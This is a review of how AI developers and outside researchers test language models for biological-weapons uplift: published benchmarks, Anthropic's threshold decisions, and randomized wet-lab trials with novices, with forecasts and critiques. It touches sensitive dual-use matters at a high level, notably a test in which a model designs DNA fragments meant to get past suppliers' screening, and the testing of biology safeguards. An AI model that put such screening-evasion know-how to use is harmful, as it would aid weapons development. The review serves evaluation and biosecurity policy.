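Epoch AI examined what eight companies had published about their biology tests. Anthropic reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini, and Google DeepMind five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Benchmarks (closed questions that a computer can mark) made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Epoch AI found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

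Anthropic was the only one of the companies to state which results on particular tests would count as alarming. Google DeepMind once aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its updated policy still called for regular testing but seemed to contain no such figures.

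Most of the published benchmarks were already saturated. Epoch AI also doubted that some of them had ever measured the right thing. ProtocolQA's makers, for example, planted its errors in published protocols, so an attacker could look up the correct version. Epoch AI's reviewers essentially agreed with Righetti's August 2024 post about what a pass or a failure proves, and they thanked him, among others, for feedback.

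Anthropic said the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score was only 43.8%. The two seem to have meant different things by "saturated". The test could no longer support an argument that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, but it could still show that one model was better than another.

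The unpublished tests were harder to judge. Companies have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, but they also left out harmless information, such as the range of possible scores, who did the red-teaming and whether the elicitation was adequate. Each company mostly ran its own tests on its own models, so nobody could say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial. Epoch AI suggested giving more weight to outside testers because companies may have an incentive to test too little or to underreport dangerous abilities.

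The tests also did not fully address two objections from sceptics of AI biorisk. The first is that making a weapon takes manual skill. The second is that it takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Epoch AI thought both objections had some force but could be overstated. Virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

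Epoch AI found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It still judged Anthropic's precautions largely justified, because the danger remained plausible after the tests and nobody had better evidence. The reviewers thought that answering the sceptics would require at least more physical tests, such as wet-lab trials. Anthropic said it had funded longer-term studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills.

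### Known weapons: precaution by default

In 2026 Anthropic's biology assessments used two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. CB-1 is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's February 2026 policy put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk.

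Anthropic has largely stopped trying to determine whether its models cross the CB-1 threshold. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether the model did. It treated the model as though it had crossed the threshold, using automated filters, controls on who could get exemptions from them, and security against theft of the weights.

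The model had passed most of the relevant tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On the VCT it scored 0.58, well above the experts' average. By then the VCT also distinguished poorly between recent Claude models. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55, but Opus 5 scored higher on an older version of the test.

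Mythos 5.1 fell short on one test, in which a model must design DNA fragments that get past suppliers' screening and assemble into a virus. It met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work. The company's position on known weapons therefore doesn't depend on the model having failed a test.

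Precautions also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic's Claude Fable models are for general use and have strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos versions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

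Once a company assumes its model is dangerous, its safeguards need testing too. SecureBio tests them with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts ranging from benign to catastrophic. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers models from ten developers over a month. Most results were stable, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A system card describes the safeguards only at launch, so it would not show a change like this.

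### New weapons: expert judgment

Anthropic still says that its models fall below CB-2. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. This wording is recent, and the earlier version focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but replacing a leading specialist seems harder than assisting a team that already has experts.

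The assessment of Mythos 5.1 came mainly from people who had worked with it. Biology experts gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic listed the model's weaknesses as poor original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Some of the doses and yields it gave turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. This supports Righetti's point that a beginner may not know what to ask.

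In one exercise that pointed the other way, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant-disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, so this result deserves some weight. But there were only five teams, all of them had the model, and they planned a defence without having to make anything work.

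Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reached the same verdict largely by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 was only modestly different and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. As a precaution on top of expert judgment, Anthropic also applied the expanded biology safeguards it had used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

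Such a process is hard for outsiders to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, points out that the process depends on tests that need a lot of human work. Open-ended work with experts can reveal poor judgment that a quiz would miss, but another group can't easily repeat it, and the result depends on whom the company recruits.

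In November Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it. He quoted Anthropic's finding that no team using a model in its research exercise had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is the closest thing to a failed test in this part of the evidence. But graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. That is an increase of almost 80% between models released less than two months apart, though Mowshowitz called the results a modest improvement overall.

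He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Mowshowitz had already written in *Claude Opus 4.6*, about an earlier model, that Anthropic's process was "breaking down". His doubt seems justified. If Anthropic places a model below the threshold mainly because of a list of weaknesses, a new tool or a better way of working could remove several of them at once, possibly after the model's release. Anthropic could make its judgment easier to check by stating in advance which results, such as a particular feasibility score, would lead it to treat a model as having crossed CB-2.

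## Laboratory trials with novices, 2025 to 2026

Righetti and Epoch AI had both called for tests in which people do laboratory work by hand. Two groups have since published randomized trials of this kind. One was a small pilot at Los Alamos, and the other was a much larger trial that Righetti helped design.

### The Los Alamos pilot

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced their study in July 2024. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in December 2025, a year after the release of o1, the model used in the study. The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience. Five could use o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each person had about three days to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, using supplied materials.

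Three people in the AI group finished on the first attempt, compared with one in the internet group. After a second attempt, the totals were four in the AI group and three in the internet group, and chemical analysis confirmed the product for three and two people, respectively. We can conclude almost nothing from a gap of one person between groups of five. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so it is unclear how many would have finished alone.

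The observations were more useful than the scores. An earlier set-up with voice and video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise future researchers to choose a task that hardly anyone can finish without AI, because otherwise any benefit would be hard to detect. The larger trial turned out to have such a task, which caused a different problem.

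### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results in February as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with Righetti as one of two senior authors.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. Then 77 people were randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. They worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests.

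Staff set a goal for each of five tasks but gave no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The people assessing the samples did not know who had used AI. The preregistered main measure was how many participants completed all three "core" tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
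| --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but the authors did not correct for testing several tasks. A benefit here is slightly surprising because cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, both standard examples of tacit knowledge.

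The authors divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group also did better at 21 of them. These 21 results are far from independent, which makes them less impressive than they sound. Anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward.

### What nine successes can show

The authors had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that when only about 6% succeed, one or two lucky people can swing the result. Five people succeeded in the internet group and four in the AI group. If two fewer had succeeded in the internet group and two more in the AI group, the headline would have been that AI doubled success.

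The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The authors calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues decided to fit a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but no benefit is still possible, and a very large one is unlikely.

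The trial gives stronger evidence about how often novices succeed than about the effect of AI. Four of 77 people succeeded, which suggests a true success rate below about 13% for similar novices given the same models and eight weeks to work.

### How it compares with the 2024 proposal

The trial comes closer than any other public trial to the "gold standard" Righetti described in 2024, but it differs from that standard on nearly every point.

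| | 2024 proposal | Active Site trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | Secure wet lab set up like a garage lab | Fully equipped professional lab |
| Materials | $50,000 each to buy equipment, with customer checks to get past | Supplied, for participants to choose from |
| Time | Perhaps three months | Eight weeks (156 hours) |
| Goal | A relatively harmless virus from start to finish | Separate tasks that model parts of the work |
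| Reward | A large payment for success | Hourly pay and a completion bonus |

The equipped lab and free materials made the work easier than it would be for someone in a garage. Splitting the work into separate tasks also made it easier, because nobody had to join the steps into one project, and the virus they produced was simpler to make than influenza. It is reassuring that so few people succeeded even under these conditions.

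But the trial left out much of the planning, buying and setting up, which is largely reading and writing, and AI might help most with that. The trial could therefore overstate how many novices would succeed in reality while understating how much difference AI makes to them. Some rules also made the work harder than it would be for a real attacker, since participants couldn't study at home, post questions on forums or email anyone for advice.

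### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%, but still expected AI to double the success rate.

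The survey also asked how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of them didn't change their estimate, and nine raised it. The fall is small compared with the disagreement in the first survey, where the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

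Righetti had hoped that a trial like this would change minds, and the survey gives some idea of how much it could. If a repeat found 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. An extra percentage point of risk of a trillion-dollar outbreak is an expected loss of about $10 billion, so even these small risks could justify quite expensive precautions.

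### Written tasks and bench work

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the Active Site trial, found a much larger effect on written and computer-based tasks. The study gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to 17%. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure seems to be a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, above the expert average of 22%. With AI, they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

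The models came from the same generation as Active Site's, so better AI doesn't explain the difference. But there are reasons for caution. Ten people did all the written tests, answering many questions each, while the other 47 did coding tasks. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were not making full use of them. AI made no difference on one virology design task, perhaps because both groups received the key scientific paper and didn't have to find it.

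*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) has been less reassuring about physical work. Its internal studies found that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This doesn't contradict the Active Site result, since some novices succeeded there too, with and without AI. AISI's more striking figure, that AI makes a non-expert almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, measures planning rather than lab work.

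In the Active Site trial, AI seemed to help with cell culture, which is mostly manual, but not with molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty is working out on a computer which pieces of DNA to join. These results also don't fit a simple divide in which AI helps with computer work but not with lab work.

### Wrong advice

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see what had happened in the cloning task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) published the findings in November as *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

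By the new count, only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group used a workable combination of DNA pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Of the 65 people who failed, 17 had carried out a workable plan and 48 had not, including some who never requested materials. The original analysis had made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, because 56 people had requested the right materials and only 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA that included the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

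Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41%. It could be lower, because people who chose wrongly might have failed anyway, and those who chose correctly may have been more careful to begin with. A generous estimate is that about 25 of the 77 people, or 32% instead of 16%, would have completed the task if all 60 who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded. Completion of all three core tasks would have risen by less, since virus production also stopped most people.

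Bad advice helps explain why having AI was no advantage in cloning, but not why the task was hard, since the internet group did about as well without any AI advice. This affects how long the null result will last, because models improve faster than hand skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find a larger effect, though novices would still need the skill to carry out the better advice.

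### Novices or experts

Another objection was that the trial tested the wrong people. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that help to experts matters more, and that better models will help experts long before they help beginners, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Companies that wait for novices to succeed in a trial will therefore get the warning late. The post also notes that past attackers were often trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

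A commenter replied with a rough calculation. If one person in a million wants to kill millions, the United States has about 300 such people among its 300 million residents but only 0.2 among its 200,000 biology PhDs. On these numbers, AI would have to add 1,500 times as much to an expert's chance of success as to a novice's before experts became the larger worry. Nobody knows the real ratio. For a novice working alone the gain may be close to zero, so a factor of 1,500 isn't absurd. The author answered that the argument was about timing, and that measuring experts would give an earlier warning whichever group was more dangerous.

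The timing argument seems right, and it applies equally to the half-trained people a LessWrong commenter mentioned in reply to Righetti's 2024 post. Active Site's two-week limit on experience excluded most of them from its trial. Within the trial, the benefit of AI for cell culture was not noticeably larger for participants with more biology experience, but participants' experience varied too little for this to mean much.

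Trials with experts are harder to run because experts differ so much from one another. The post suggests giving each expert two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing each person's two results. This would control for the differences between people, though finding two equally hard tasks would still be difficult.

### Righetti's lessons

In February 2026 Righetti, by then at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote about what he had learned. He agreed that studies of experts should start soon, but expected them to be harder in other ways too, because success is difficult to define when a team is designing something new and the research itself needs closer oversight.

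He worried most about timing. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but this trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and then ran for eight weeks. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received two of them, GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, which left little time to use either.

He therefore proposed running a large trial about every six months, alongside the quick tests that companies do for each release. The trials would show how far to trust the quick tests. He recognised that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights. The Active Site results also came out six months after the last session, so even with twice-yearly trials, the results would cover models that were already out of date unless the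 analysis became faster.

Righetti had expected people to assume that money would be a bigger obstacle than it was. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. It cost about $12,400 per participant, a quarter of the grant each person would have received under the 2024 proposal. A benchmark can be rerun on every new model for very little money, but according to METR's post, models now beat most benchmarks within months. Righetti thought people who could organise such a trial were scarcer than money.

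He also argued that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Filters for biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and using them early gives a company time to reduce false alarms. Acting early is easier to defend than waiting for proof. Anthropic had already done much the same with Claude Opus 4.

Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial. After learning the first result, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They made those predictions before the SecureBio and RAND analysis appeared. By early December 2026, more than fifteen months after the last session, nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models.
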